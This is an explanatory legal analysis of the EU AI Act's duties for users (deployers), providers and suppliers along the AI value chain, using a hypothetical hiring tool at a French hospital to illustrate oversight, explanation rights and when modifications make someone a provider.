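A user had few duties under Article 29 apart from reporting faults. The hospital had to follow the instructions and use them to monitor the software. It had to ensure that any input data it controlled were relevant, and keep any logs it controlled. It also had to use the provider's information in any data protection impact assessment that the GDPR already required.

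The user's oversight duties therefore depended largely on the provider's instructions. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found it strange that the law placed no duty of human oversight directly on the user. If the Canadian firm instructed recruiters to read a sample of rejected applications every week, the hospital had to do so, but if a more reckless provider required very little, the hospital could do very little and still comply with Article 29. Providers also have a commercial reason to require little oversight, because customers pay for the staff time.

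Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius compared the proposal with a stricter leaked draft from January 2021, which would have required providers to specify organisational measures and users to carry them out. The measures would have had to let overseers decide against using the system "without any reason to fear negative consequences". The published proposal instead stressed the user's discretion to organise its own staff and resources, and mentioned the overseers' competence, training and authority only in the recitals.

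The deleted wording addressed a real problem. A recruiter who has three minutes for each vacancy and must justify to a manager every departure from the ranking will rarely depart from it.

The rule on logs was vague. The hospital had to keep them for a period "appropriate" to the system's purpose and the hospital's other legal obligations. In comments collected by the Council of the EU, Poland asked what this meant, and Spain wanted a minimum number of years so that evidence would survive for fines, liability claims and criminal trials. The Act eventually set a minimum of six months, much shorter than Spain had in mind. If a nurse takes eight months to find a lawyer, the hospital may already have lawfully deleted the evidence.

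### Harm that depends on how an organisation uses AI

The main objection to this division of duties is that many harms arise from how and where an organisation uses a system. Two hospitals can buy the same software to rank nurses' applications. Recruiters at one use the ranking to decide which applications to read first, but they read them all. The other sets a high pass mark and rejects every application below it unread. A nurse's chances differ greatly between the two hospitals, but no test the firm ran in Canada would show the difference.

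Divided control also lets each side blame the other, a problem Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius described in connection with the ban on social scoring by public authorities. The vendor can blame its customers for bad outcomes, while the customers can claim that the score never fully decided anything, so nobody may be clearly liable. The same could easily happen in recruitment, where the firm would point out that a recruiter makes the final decision and the hospital would say that it followed the manual.

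In a joint opinion that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius quote, the EU's data protection authorities also criticised the proposal for never mentioning the individual affected by an AI system, which they called a "blind spot". Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius added that this would weaken enforcement, because only those with obligations under the law could challenge a regulator's decision. The Canadian firm could contest an order to recall its software, but a nurse could not contest a decision to leave it on sale. In data protection, by contrast, individual complaints have led to important judgments where regulators were reluctant to take on powerful companies.

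They also doubted whether market surveillance authorities, which normally deal with makers and sellers, were suited to supervising users. Investigating how a hospital's recruiters use a ranking of applicants is closer to a labour inspection than to the authorities' usual work.

Some of this criticism needs qualifying. Article 29 was ambitious for product law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius acknowledge that no earlier law of this type had put duties on users after installation or first use. The article also left users' other legal duties in place, so the hospital was still bound by discrimination law as an employer and by the GDPR when it handled applicants' data. But apart from the logs, Article 29 required the hospital to produce little evidence that would help anyone enforce those laws.

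### The case for leaving most duties with the provider

There is still a good case for giving the provider most of the work. When the Canadian firm corrects its model, every customer benefits. If a hundred hospitals each had to test the same software, they would repeat one another's work, and many would do it badly. A small clinic lacks the training data and the staff to analyse it.

In the governments' comments of 2021, Belgium asked who would be responsible for reducing risks and for paying when something went wrong, and whether the parties could settle this by contract. It warned of "the danger that all responsibilities will then be transferred to the user". A large software company can put such a clause in its standard terms, and a hospital may lack the bargaining power to refuse it. Duties that the law places on the provider protect the hospital from such a clause, at least in its dealings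 with the authorities.

Other governments worried about duplication and burdens. Poland asked why the provider should manage risks under one law while the user assessed similar risks under another. Denmark warned against unnecessary administrative and financial burdens on providers or users. The Netherlands pointed out that small providers and users often lacked the right expertise, and asked for tools, roadmaps or checklists to guide them.

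Not all the comments favoured light duties for users, however. Poland also suggested a new article under which people whose legal position depends on an AI system would be told about its features and limits. The Netherlands was examining whether the people affected had enough legal protection, and wanted clearer rules for organisations with more than one role, especially public bodies that build systems for themselves. These were early positions, and several governments were still studying the proposal.

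The case for concentrating duties on the provider is much weaker for the pass mark, the time recruiters get, and the decision to leave rejected applications unread. The hospital makes these choices, and the provider may never hear of them. Requiring the hospital to make them carefully would not duplicate anything the provider does.

### From user to deployer

The new name, "deployer", is clearer than "user", which can suggest the person at the keyboard or even the applicant who uploads a CV. The definition hardly changed and still covers anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The deployer's duties, now in Article 26, changed considerably.

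| | User under the proposal | Deployer under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Carry out the measures in the instructions | Also assign it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Input data under its control | Relevant | Relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Logs under its control | Keep for an appropriate period | Keep for an appropriate period of at least six months |
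| Risks found during use | Stop using the system; tell the provider or distributor | Also tell the market surveillance authority |
| Employees | No specific duty | Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work |
| People affected by decisions | No specific duty for hiring software | Tell them about the use of a system on the Annex III list |
| EU database | No duty to register | Public authorities must register their use |

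The duty in the first row addresses the criticism about weak instructions. Even if the manual is undemanding, the law now requires a hospital to choose suitable people to oversee the software and to support them. The Act does not define "support", but three minutes per vacancy hardly seems to count. The Act also partly closes the gap in monitoring after sale, because deployers must now give providers relevant information about how the system performs.

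Article 27 adds a duty for some deployers, who must assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, for nearly all the uses listed in Annex III. It also applies to companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance.

The French hospital would have to describe how it plans to use the ranking software, how often and for how long. It would also have to identify the groups likely to be affected and the harm they might suffer, and explain who will oversee the software and what it will do if harm occurs, including how applicants can complain. It would then have to notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

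A supermarket chain could use the same software to hire ten times as many people without making this assessment, even though its applicants may lose just as much from an unfair rejection. One can argue for stricter rules for public bodies because they have a special duty to respect fundamental rights and because people who depend on a public service often cannot go elsewhere, but neither reason helps the supermarket's applicants.

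The assessment is also less demanding than its name suggests. In similar cases, the hospital may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. It does not have to consult nurses or wait for an authority's approval. The Act sets no maximum fine for breaching Article 27, so the penalty for skipping the assessment depends largely on national law.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union allowed deployers to refer to their data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, in their fundamental rights impact assessment where the two overlap. The AI Office, the Commission department that helps to enforce the Act, must allow for this in its template. This sensibly saves work, as long as deployers remember that the two assessments cover different questions. A hospital's data protection assessment may cover how it stores CVs but not whether older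 nurses have a fair chance of being hired.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision a right to an explanation. A nurse whom the hospital rejects on the basis of the software's output can ask the hospital for a clear and meaningful explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect the nurse to a similar degree, and the nurse must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a recruiter approved the result, so it is broader than the GDPR's main rule on automated decisions, which concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

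The nurse's right depends in practice on the information the firm supplies under Article 13, because the hospital can explain only what it understands. A meaningful explanation might tell a Romanian nurse that the software had found no recognised diploma, rather than only that it gave a score of 73, so that the nurse could see the mistake and challenge it.

The Digital Omnibus on AI does not include Article 86, the right to an explanation, among the postponed provisions, which suggests that the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify hiring software as high-risk have been postponed until December 2027. A nurse who asked for an explanation now would therefore probably have to rely on the GDPR.

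### AI literacy after 2026

Article 4 of the Act sets out the AI literacy duty, which the legislators relaxed in 2026. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. The original duty, which applied from February 2025, required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy only as far as they could.

Under the amended article, organisations need only support the development of AI literacy and need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. They must still consider what their staff already know, how the system will be used and whom it will affect. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply.

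The change is smaller than it seems, because the original duty already required only best efforts, but it makes the duty harder to enforce. Under the old wording, an inspector could ask whether the hospital's recruiters knew enough to question a ranking, whereas now the hospital can answer that it offered them a course.

For high-risk systems, Article 26 will limit the damage by requiring the people who oversee the software to be competent and trained. But it does not apply until December 2027, and it covers only the people the hospital assigns to oversight. A ward manager who treats the shortlist as an objective measure of quality may not be one of them.

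### What is still missing

Under the Act, people can complain to an authority, and consumer organisations can bring collective actions over some breaches, though a job applicant is probably not a consumer for this purpose. The Act still gives people no right to sue a provider or user for breaking its rules, a gap that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found in the proposal. Smuha and Yeung's criticism that redress is ineffective therefore still applies to most of the duties in this chain. The nurse can demand an explanation from the hospital, but cannot go to court under the Act to make the firm repair its model.

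The nurse may get the most help from a public body that enforces discrimination law. Under the proposal, such a body could obtain the documentation for a high-risk system and, if that was not enough, ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. The 2026 amendments state expressly that this access extends to bodies that protect the right to non-discrimination. They also route requests through the market surveillance authority, which must, where necessary, obtain the information from the provider or deployer without undue delay.

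This could solve much of the evidence problem, because the hospital's logs and the firm's test results would be in one place. It depends on the equality body taking up the case and the market surveillance authority responding quickly. If either takes more than six months, the hospital's logs may be gone.

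## The AI value chain: the proposal's straight line and the Act's wider view

The duties described so far fall on the businesses that sell the hiring software and the hospital that uses it, but other companies may have helped make the software. Suppose the Canadian firm bought its training data from a job site, built its ranking on another company's language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), and uses an online service to turn scanned CVs into text. Each of these suppliers can affect which nurses reach the shortlist. The 2021 proposal hardly covered them, but the Act gives some of them duties.

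### Where the proposal uses the term

The European Commission promised obligations for all value chain participants in Section 3.5 of its memorandum, which deals with fundamental rights. Section 5.2.1 gives providers and users as examples and describes the key participants as "clearly defined", and Section 5.2.3 adds importers, distributors and authorised representatives. The proposal's financial statement, which covers its cost to the EU budget, also lists obligations on all participants among the law's objectives, as Engler and Renda (2022) point out in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*. No article of the proposal defines the value chain.

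All the memorandum's examples are organisations that sell, pass on or use a finished system. Recital 60 is broader, mentioning the "complexity" of the value chain and listing suppliers of software, tools, components, pre-trained models, data and network services. It says these suppliers should cooperate "as appropriate" with providers, users and authorities.

The job site, the CV-reading service and the maker of the language model all belong on that list, so the Commission had noticed the wider chain. But a recital cannot create a duty on its own, and no article of the proposal required these suppliers to help the Canadian firm.

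### Supply chain and value chain

The proposal's articles imply a simple sequence in which one provider finishes a system, an importer and a distributor pass it on, and a user runs it. Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, and Renda, of CEPS, called this a linear view.

In ordinary trade, a supply chain consists of the businesses that hand over a finished product: here, the Canadian firm, the Irish importer, the reseller and finally the hospital. A value chain also includes everyone who contributes to making the product. Engler and Renda define the AI value chain as the organisational process of developing a system and putting it into use. They list seven stages: defining the problem, collecting and preparing data, training a model, retraining it, testing it, integrating it into software, and deploying it. A different company can carry out each stage, and the order can vary.

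Although many researchers call this wider network a "supply chain", the difference between the two matters for the law. Importers and distributors check a product as it changes hands, but many faults arise while companies are making it. For example, an importer who looks for the CE marking will not notice that the job site's data contain few older nurses.

The proposal made the provider responsible for everything inside its product, but an AI provider cannot always test what it has bought.

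### Seven ways to build an AI system

Engler and Renda described seven common arrangements and discussed them at two expert workshops to see how far the straight line fits real businesses. The table uses their examples. Its last two columns assume that every example is high-risk, though not all of them would be in practice.

| Arrangement | Example | Provider under the proposal | Can that firm meet the requirements? |
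|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | A warehouse company builds software to assign tasks to its own staff | The warehouse company | Yes, it controls the code, the data and the use |
| Contracted | A contractor builds fraud detection for a bank | The bank | Only with the contractor's help |
| Restricted access | A company sells facial recognition through an app or online interface | The company | Yes, if it sells the system for that purpose |
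| Software without data | A vendor sells colleges a program that learns from their data to set tuition fees | Probably the vendor | No, and neither can the college alone |
| Learning system | A vendor sells robotic arms that keep learning at work | The vendor, unless the customer's data change the system enough | Yes at the time of sale, but less surely afterwards |
| Fine-tuning | A developer retrains another company's general chatbot on insurance questions | The second developer, if it gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose | Largely, because it has the model itself |
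| Integration | A company combines video, audio and text analysis to supervise exams | The company that combines them | Only with information from its suppliers |

The proposal fits two cases well: the in-house case, and the case where a company sells access to a system it built for a specific high-risk purpose. In the other cases, the provider may lack something it needs.

The legal definition of a provider includes an organisation that has a system developed for it, as well as one that develops a system itself. If the French hospital paid a contractor to write its ranking software, the hospital would be the provider. It would owe all the provider's duties for software it might not understand, while the contractor would owe nothing under the proposal. The hospital could require the contractor's help in the contract, but it would need to know what to ask for. Engler and Renda warned that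 this division of duties could encourage companies to sell their services as contractors rather than sell finished software.

Access through an online interface creates a problem when the model has no particular purpose. The Canadian firm can send a job application to the language model and receive an answer, but it cannot inspect the model or the data behind it. Yet the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system by turning the model into a hiring tool. The model's maker would usually have avoided the proposal's main duties because it had sold nothing for a high-risk purpose.

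The firm can still test the model from outside. Testing 800 old applications in 20 versions each, with the age or layout changed, would mean paying for 16,000 requests. The firm might have to repeat the test whenever the maker updated the model. Engler and Renda worried that such charges would discourage thorough testing. Requests have become much cheaper since 2022, so cost is probably a smaller obstacle than the closed model. The test might show that the model ranks older nurses lower, but the firm would struggle to find out why.

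Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on more specific data) causes less difficulty when the second developer has its own copy of the model. That developer can examine and change the copy, so making the developer the provider is reasonable, though it still needs to know how the original developer trained the model. If a system keeps learning from a customer's data, the vendor has some influence over whether that data will turn the customer into the provider, because the vendor sets out in its conformity assessment which later changes it has planned for.

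Engler and Renda acknowledged that some businesses would fall between these types, such as OpenAI, which in 2022 was starting to offer fine-tuning through an online interface. They left out companies that only collect or prepare data, because such a company could never be a provider under the proposal. So even this broader account omits the job site, although its data may affect the ranking more than anything the reseller does.

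### Software without data

The hardest case is the software vendor who supplies no data, because neither vendor nor customer can see the whole system. Suppose a Berlin company sells the French hospital a program with code for training a ranking model, but no trained model. The hospital loads its own hiring records, and the program learns from them and begins to rank applicants. The vendor never sees the records, and the hospital cannot read or change the code. Another hospital using the same program could get a quite different ranking.

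Engler and Renda write that, on the most straightforward reading of the proposal, the vendor is the provider because it developed technology that becomes an AI system once the customer adds data. But the proposal defined an AI system partly by its ability to generate outputs, and this program cannot rank anyone until the hospital trains it. One could therefore argue that the vendor has not sold an AI system.

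The hospital might also become the provider in the vendor's place by loading its records, if this counts as a substantial modification. Whether it does would depend largely on what the vendor had written in its conformity assessment. Engler and Renda expected most vendors to prefer to remain the provider, since few customers would buy a program that required them to go through a conformity assessment.

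Whoever is the provider, the requirements are difficult to meet. Article 10 requires examining the training data, which only the hospital has. Article 15 requires the instructions to declare a level of accuracy, but the vendor has to write them before the model exists. The vendor can report how the program performed on sample data, but that may be a poor guide to its performance at this hospital. Article 11 requires documentation of both the design and the data, so each side could write only part of the file. For the risk management required by Article 9, the hospital is more likely to notice harm to its applicants, but only the vendor can redesign the program.

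An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. The hospital's records contain 460 applications from nurses under 50, of whom recruiters hired 138 (30%), and 40 from older nurses, of whom they hired two (5%). People who qualified long ago rarely got the job, so the program learns to rank new applicants like them lower. The vendor had tested the program on sample records in which recruiters hired both groups at the same rate, and truthfully reported finding no gap.

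The hospital may notice that older nurses no longer appear on the shortlist. It can see the old hiring decisions that the program learned from, but it may not know that the program uses the year of qualification. The vendor knows which details the program can use but has never seen those decisions. They could find the cause quite quickly if they worked together, but the proposal did not clearly require them to.

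In April 2022, two committees of the European Parliament suggested that a contract could make the user responsible for data governance if only the user had the data. Engler and Renda welcomed the clarification but noted that it did not extend to transparency, accuracy or robustness. The Act did not adopt the committees' suggestion. Engler and Renda would have preferred vendors to offer many more options for customising their programs, or to develop systems under contract instead. A vendor could also help by building in a bias test that runs on the customer's records and reports only the results, although the customer would still have to understand the results and be willing to share them.

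### What became of the recommendations

Engler and Renda made six recommendations, and the Act followed them to very different degrees:

- **Discourage high-risk uses of general-purpose models through an online interface.** The Act still allows them. It partly adopts one of the suggested remedies, cooperation from the model's maker, by requiring written agreements on technical access and assistance.
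- **Introduce soft commitments for makers of general-purpose models.** The Act went further and gave them binding duties, with a voluntary code of practice to help them comply.
- **Discourage software without data for high-risk uses.** The Act has no specific rule on this arrangement.
- **Exempt open-source AI.** The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under the disclosure rules. Open-source general-purpose models get only partial relief.
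- **Clarify who the provider is in common business models.** Article 25 of the Act covers more situations than the proposal did, but does not go through the different arrangements.
- **Adopt Parliament's new duties for users.** The Act did this in large part, through the deployer's duties on oversight and on informing applicants.

These overlaps do not show that the paper changed the law, since others were asking for similar things. Who counts as the provider also remained partly unsettled. In June 2026, the AI Office was still writing guidelines on high-risk systems, according to CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a Brussels think tank whose members include technology companies and regulators.

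### The accountability horizon

Even a company that wants to cooperate may not know whom to ask. It may understand little about others only one or two steps away in the supply chain, and may not even know that they exist. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call this limit the "accountability horizon" in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*.

Cobbe and colleagues build on the older "many hands" problem: when many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Earlier work on algorithms mostly looked for those people inside a single organisation. They argue that this is no longer enough, because companies now build software from online services that other companies continue to control. For example, a home thermostat may depend on a weather service that in turn depends on other people's thermometers.

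The CV-reading service runs on its owner's computers and can change at any time, unlike a machine part, such as a steel bolt, that a manufacturer buys and keeps. Suppose the service switches to a cheaper language model in March and begins to misread older diplomas. The Canadian firm has changed nothing, so its version number stays the same and its logs may not show what happened, and the model's maker may never have heard of the firm.

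*Position is Power* (2025) gives another example, system prompts, which are the standing instructions that companies give a language model. Several companies in a chain can each add instructions, but each sees only its own. The model's maker might tell it to be cautious about medical claims, and the CV-reading service might tell it to leave out anything doubtful. Both instructions are reasonable, but together they could lead the model to omit a nurse's unusual, genuine qualification before the ranking begins.

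*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may not reach the organisation that uses the AI. A supplier may keep the risk confidential, may not know that it has created one, or may have supplied something that becomes risky only in combination with other technology. A contract can help with confidentiality but does much less about the other two, because a supplier cannot share knowledge it does not have, and someone must test the parts together to find risks that arise from combining them.

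In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how large these networks are. They started with 36 major model providers, ran Google searches for each month since November 2022, and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. The result covers about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 without those that appeared only rarely. Of the 50 relationships they tried to check by hand, 45 matched the source on every point they examined, one had the wrong status, and four could not be checked.

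Cen and colleagues describe the result as a network, unlike the proposal's straight line. A company can be a supplier in one relationship and a customer in another, and users' data can flow back to improve the model they use. Connections can also be indirect. According to one entry, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, got access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft.

The map has limits as evidence about regulation. Its sources are mostly in English, it covers the big model makers best, and it leaves out private deals. It also includes investors and regulators, who supply no part of a product. It shows how densely the industry is connected, but the Canadian firm could not use it to count the companies that contribute to its own software.

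### What the Act changed

Article 3 of the Act defines more than 60 terms, but not "value chain", even after the July 2026 amendments. The Act differs from the proposal in who has duties.

| | Proposal of 2021 | The Act, including the July 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of "value chain" | None | None |
| Main places where the term appears | Memorandum, financial statement, Recital 60 | Heading of Article 25, and recitals |
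| Subject of the main article | Article 28: obligations of distributors, importers, users and other third parties | Article 25: responsibilities along the AI value chain |
| "Operator" | Provider, user, authorised representative, importer and distributor | The same roles, with "deployer" for "user", plus the product manufacturer |
| "Downstream provider" | Not used | The provider of a system that integrates an AI model, whether its own or someone else's |
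| Suppliers of components and services | Should cooperate, according to a recital | Must agree in writing on the help they will give the provider of a high-risk system, with an exception for most open-source suppliers |
| Makers of general-purpose models | No separate duties | Separate duties in Chapter V, and the duty to agree on help when their model is part of a high-risk system |

The proposal used the term "value chain" only in its explanatory parts, while the Act uses it in the heading of Article 25. The duties come from the paragraphs under that heading. *Article 25*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, gives the current text. Paragraph 4 applies to anyone who supplies an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components or processes for a high-risk system. The legislators added "AI model" to that list in July 2026. Models arguably already counted as components, so the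 addition mostly removes a doubt.

Recitals 84 to 90 explain the article. Recitals 84 and 86 cover companies that take over the provider's role and the help the original provider should give them. Under Recital 85, providers of general-purpose systems should cooperate with those who build high-risk systems from them, so that the parties share responsibility fairly. Recital 87 covers product manufacturers, Recital 88 suppliers, Recital 89 the open-source exception, and Recital 90 model contracts.

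The wider view is clearest in Recital 88, which recognises that several parties often supply a provider for purposes such as model training, retraining, testing and evaluation, and integration into software. These are four of the seven stages that Engler and Renda had listed, in the same order and almost the same words, so the drafters may well have used their paper.

The revised definition of "operator" is still narrower than the value chain. The CV-reading service is part of the chain because the Canadian firm uses it in a high-risk system, but this does not make it an operator, so provisions that apply only to operators do not cover it. "Downstream provider" is a more useful term for describing AI in practice, since a model and the system built on it may come from different companies. The Canadian firm is a downstream provider if it builds its software on a language model, whether that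 model is its own or another company's.

The Act improves several of the seven arrangements without changing who the provider is. A contractor that builds software for the hospital and the company that offers its language model through an online interface now both have to agree on what information and assistance they will give. But the Berlin vendor and the hospital still hold different parts of the system, and the Act does not clearly settle which of them is the provider.

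The job site's position is also uncertain. Recital 60 of the proposal named suppliers of data, but the list in Article 25(4) does not include them. A dataset may count as a component, and a company that cleans or labels data may supply a service, but a site that only sells its records could argue that it supplies neither.

### Are the Act's roles too fixed?

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that the Act still assumes too orderly a value chain, with three main layers: the maker of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system, and the deployer or other operators. In practice, businesses combine models, switch suppliers and compete with their own customers. They conclude that the law should aim for "value-chain neutrality", meaning it should not favour one way of organising production without good reason.

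They compare this with telecoms law. Internet calling services did much the same job as telephone companies, but some of the rules for telephone companies did not apply to them. This unfair competition caused years of complaints, until a later EU law removed the distinction. A law that defines today's roles too precisely could cause the same trouble when technology shifts the work to other roles.

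Online platforms that host models for other companies do not fit well into the roles the Act defines. Microsoft's catalogue offered more than 1,700 models at the time of the paper. The Act defines a distributor as someone who makes an AI *system* available, whereas these platforms mostly offer models. Treating a platform as the provider of every model it hosts would also be strange, because it did not develop most of them. Yet a platform may be the only company that knows who uses a faulty model and can warn them all quickly. It may fall under Article 25(4) as the supplier of a service, but that is not certain.

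AI agents raise another difficulty. An agent plans a series of steps and carries them out with tools such as search engines. Suppose the next version of the Canadian firm's system checks each nurse's diploma in an official register and searches the web for information about former employers. It finds an old article about a scandal at one clinic and lowers the ranking of a nurse who worked there, although the nurse had nothing to do with the scandal.

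The search company has influenced the ranking without knowing that it was part of a hiring system. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that the two systems connect only while the agent is running. The Canadian firm would struggle to get a written agreement from the search company. The open-source exception probably does not help, because free-to-use services do not usually come with an open-source licence. It is unsettled whether Article 25(4) covers such services.

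The Canadian firm is still answerable for the hiring system when the agent uses a search engine, because it is the provider and decided to let the agent search the web. It can limit the agent to sources it has tested, record what each search returned, and prevent the agent from using information about a former employer's reputation. These measures may make the product less capable or more expensive. Because the provider's role is fixed, a rejected nurse or an inspector knows whom to approach first.

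The existing categories also cover more than the criticism might suggest. Staes-Polet, of the non-profit The Future Society, explains in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* that the law imposes requirements on both the underlying models and the agents built on them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) separates the provider of an agent from the maker of its model, since they may be different companies with different duties. Mila, a Montreal research institute, notes in its policy brief *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that many current products coordinate several agents under one provider's control. The brief focuses on agents that interact across company boundaries, where no single provider is in control.

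Meyers and colleagues accept part of the case for fixed roles. They say that making one company primarily responsible before a product goes on sale can be useful, because it keeps several companies from repeating the same checks. They object more strongly to fixed roles after the sale, when harm may take forms that nobody foresaw. Everyone in the chain should then make sure that the others have the information they need to solve the problem. In the CV-reading example, the service could tell its customers that it had changed models.

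If everyone has a general duty to share information, each company can say that another should have spoken first, which brings back the problem of many hands. An authority also needs to know whom it can order to take a product off the market. Shared duties therefore work better when they add to the provider's responsibility than when they replace it.

CERRE published both papers with support or contributions from its members. These included Amazon and Microsoft, which run platforms for models, for the 2025 paper, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft for the 2026 paper. CERRE says the views are the authors' own. The difficulties the papers describe are real, but companies that supply many others would benefit from a narrow reading of suppliers' duties.

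The criticism is most convincing for agents with no particular purpose. A hospital manager might ask an AI office assistant to book a meeting room in the morning and rank 40 nurses' job applications in the afternoon. Meyers and colleagues expect such agents to move in and out of high-risk uses as their tasks change, whereas the Act's rules suit systems with a more stable purpose. The assistant's provider may never have meant it for recruitment. If the manager's request counts as changing the assistant's intended purpose, the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system, probably without anyone there realising it.

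## When changing a system makes someone its provider

If the hospital became the provider of that assistant, it would have all the duties that the Canadian firm has for its hiring software, even though another company built the assistant from data the hospital has never seen.

Article 28 of the proposal and Article 25 of the Act shift the provider's duties in this way because a provider can assess only the system it sold. Without these rules, the first provider would be responsible for changes it did not make and may not know about, while the customer who made them would have no more duties than any other customer.

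### The two articles compared

The table sets the European Commission's proposal beside the current text of the Act, which the AI Act Service Desk publishes.

| Situation | Proposal | The Act, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebranding | Article 28(1)(a): whoever places a high-risk system on the market or puts it into service under its own name becomes a provider | Article 25(1)(a): whoever puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market or in service becomes the provider, though a contract may allocate the duties differently |
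| Substantial modification | Article 28(1)(c): whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes a provider | Article 25(1)(b): the same, if the system remains high-risk |
| New purpose for a high-risk system | Article 28(1)(b): whoever changes the purpose becomes a provider | Article 25(1)(b) again, because a change of purpose can be a substantial modification |
| New purpose that makes a system high-risk | No express rule | Article 25(1)(c): whoever changes the purpose becomes the provider, even of a general-purpose system |
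| AI inside a regulated product | Article 24: the manufacturer has the provider's duties if the AI is sold with the product and under its name | Article 25(3): the same for safety components, including those the manufacturer adds later |
| The first provider | Article 28(2): released after a substantial modification or a change of purpose, but not after rebranding | Article 25(2): released in every case under Article 25(1), but usually has to help the new provider |

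In the proposal, the clause on changed purposes covered only systems that were already high-risk. If the French hospital had bought the version of the software that ranks suppliers of bed linen and fed it nurses' applications, the clause would not have applied, because that version was not high-risk. An authority could have argued that the hospital had put a high-risk system into service under its own name. That argument would have worked better against a company that had built a new hiring product on someone else's model than against a hospital that had only entered different data. The Act's clause covers systems that become high-risk through a change of purpose, and it expressly includes general-purpose systems.

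The proposal's clause was also too broad. Read literally, it would have made a hospital a provider for using the hiring software to rank bed-linen suppliers, because this changed the purpose of a high-risk system, even though nobody's rights were at stake. Under the Act, changing a high-risk system makes someone its provider only if the system remains high-risk.

The other important difference concerns rebranding. Suppose the reseller sells the Canadian firm's software as its own product. Under the proposal, the reseller became a provider and the firm remained one, because the release clause did not cover rebranding. Under the Act, the firm stops being the provider of that system, so an inspector has one company to hold responsible and neither company can wait for the other to act. But the duties move from the firm that wrote the software to a business that may have changed only the label.

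The Act softens this by making the rebranding rule "without prejudice to" contracts that allocate the obligations differently. It is unclear whether such a contract can keep the firm responsible to the authorities or only settles which company does the work and pays for it. Inspectors would need to know this to decide which company to hold responsible for a faulty product.

The Act also narrows the first provider's release from its duties. Under the proposal, it was no longer a provider "for the purposes of this Regulation", whereas under the Act it is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system". So if one hospital retrains its copy, the first provider clearly remains responsible for the copies at every other hospital.

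The rule for product manufacturers changed less. The Act extends it to AI that a manufacturer puts into service under its name after selling the product, such as an update that stops a surgical robot's arm when it moves too close to an artery. The rule no longer covers makers of machinery, because the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union moved the machinery regulation to a different section of Annex I in July 2026.

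### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3 of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after a system goes on sale or into use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act contains the same definition.

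The proposal's definition covered any later change that affected compliance or purpose, whether or not it was planned. The only exception was for changes to systems that keep learning after sale, if the provider had determined those changes in advance and assessed them. The Act keeps that exception and also excludes planned changes to any other high-risk system.

It is harder to say when a change "affects" compliance. Suppose retraining cuts the miss rate for older nurses from 30% to 20%. This improvement could still count, because the definition does not require a change to make anything worse. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, compares this definition with the one in the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding handbook on EU product rules. Under the Blue Guide, a modified product counts as new only if the change was not foreseen in the original risk assessment,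 the change alters the hazard or raises the risk, and someone then supplies the product or puts it into service. The retrained software would probably not meet that test, because the risk has fallen.

Schnurr suggests asking whether the change adds functions that create or increase risks, or significantly affects performance, bias, robustness or how easily people can interpret the output. These questions would help, but "significantly" still needs a threshold. A hospital may also be unable to tell whether a change affects compliance until it has run the tests that a provider would run.

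A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer keeps using it. If the Canadian firm made the change, it remains the provider and carries out the assessment. The Blue Guide does not require repeating tests on parts that the change does not affect. However, a hospital that has just become the provider can rely on the earlier tests only if it can get them from the firm.

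The same test matters for software already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply. That software is exempt until its design changes significantly, and under Recital 177 of the Act, a "significant change" is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Retraining exempt software on new data could therefore bring it under the rules.

### Four changes to the hiring software

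Suppose first that the hospital puts its logo on the software and changes nothing else. Article 25(1)(a) includes deployers among those who can become providers this way and does not require them to sell anything. Read literally, it makes the hospital the software's provider.

That seems excessive if the logo appears only on the login page, next to the Canadian firm's name. In ordinary product law, buyers use the name on a product to identify who is responsible for it, and the hospital has no buyers. One could therefore argue that a logo on a login page does not count as putting a name on the system. The argument is reasonable, but the Act's wording does not clearly support it, so the hospital should get the firm to agree in the contract to keep the provider's duties.

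Retraining the software on the hospital's own staff records is more serious. The records show which nurses received good appraisals and which took a lot of sick leave, so the software may learn to reject applicants who resemble nurses with chronic illnesses. The firm never tested for this. Unless the firm planned for such retraining, the hospital has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider.

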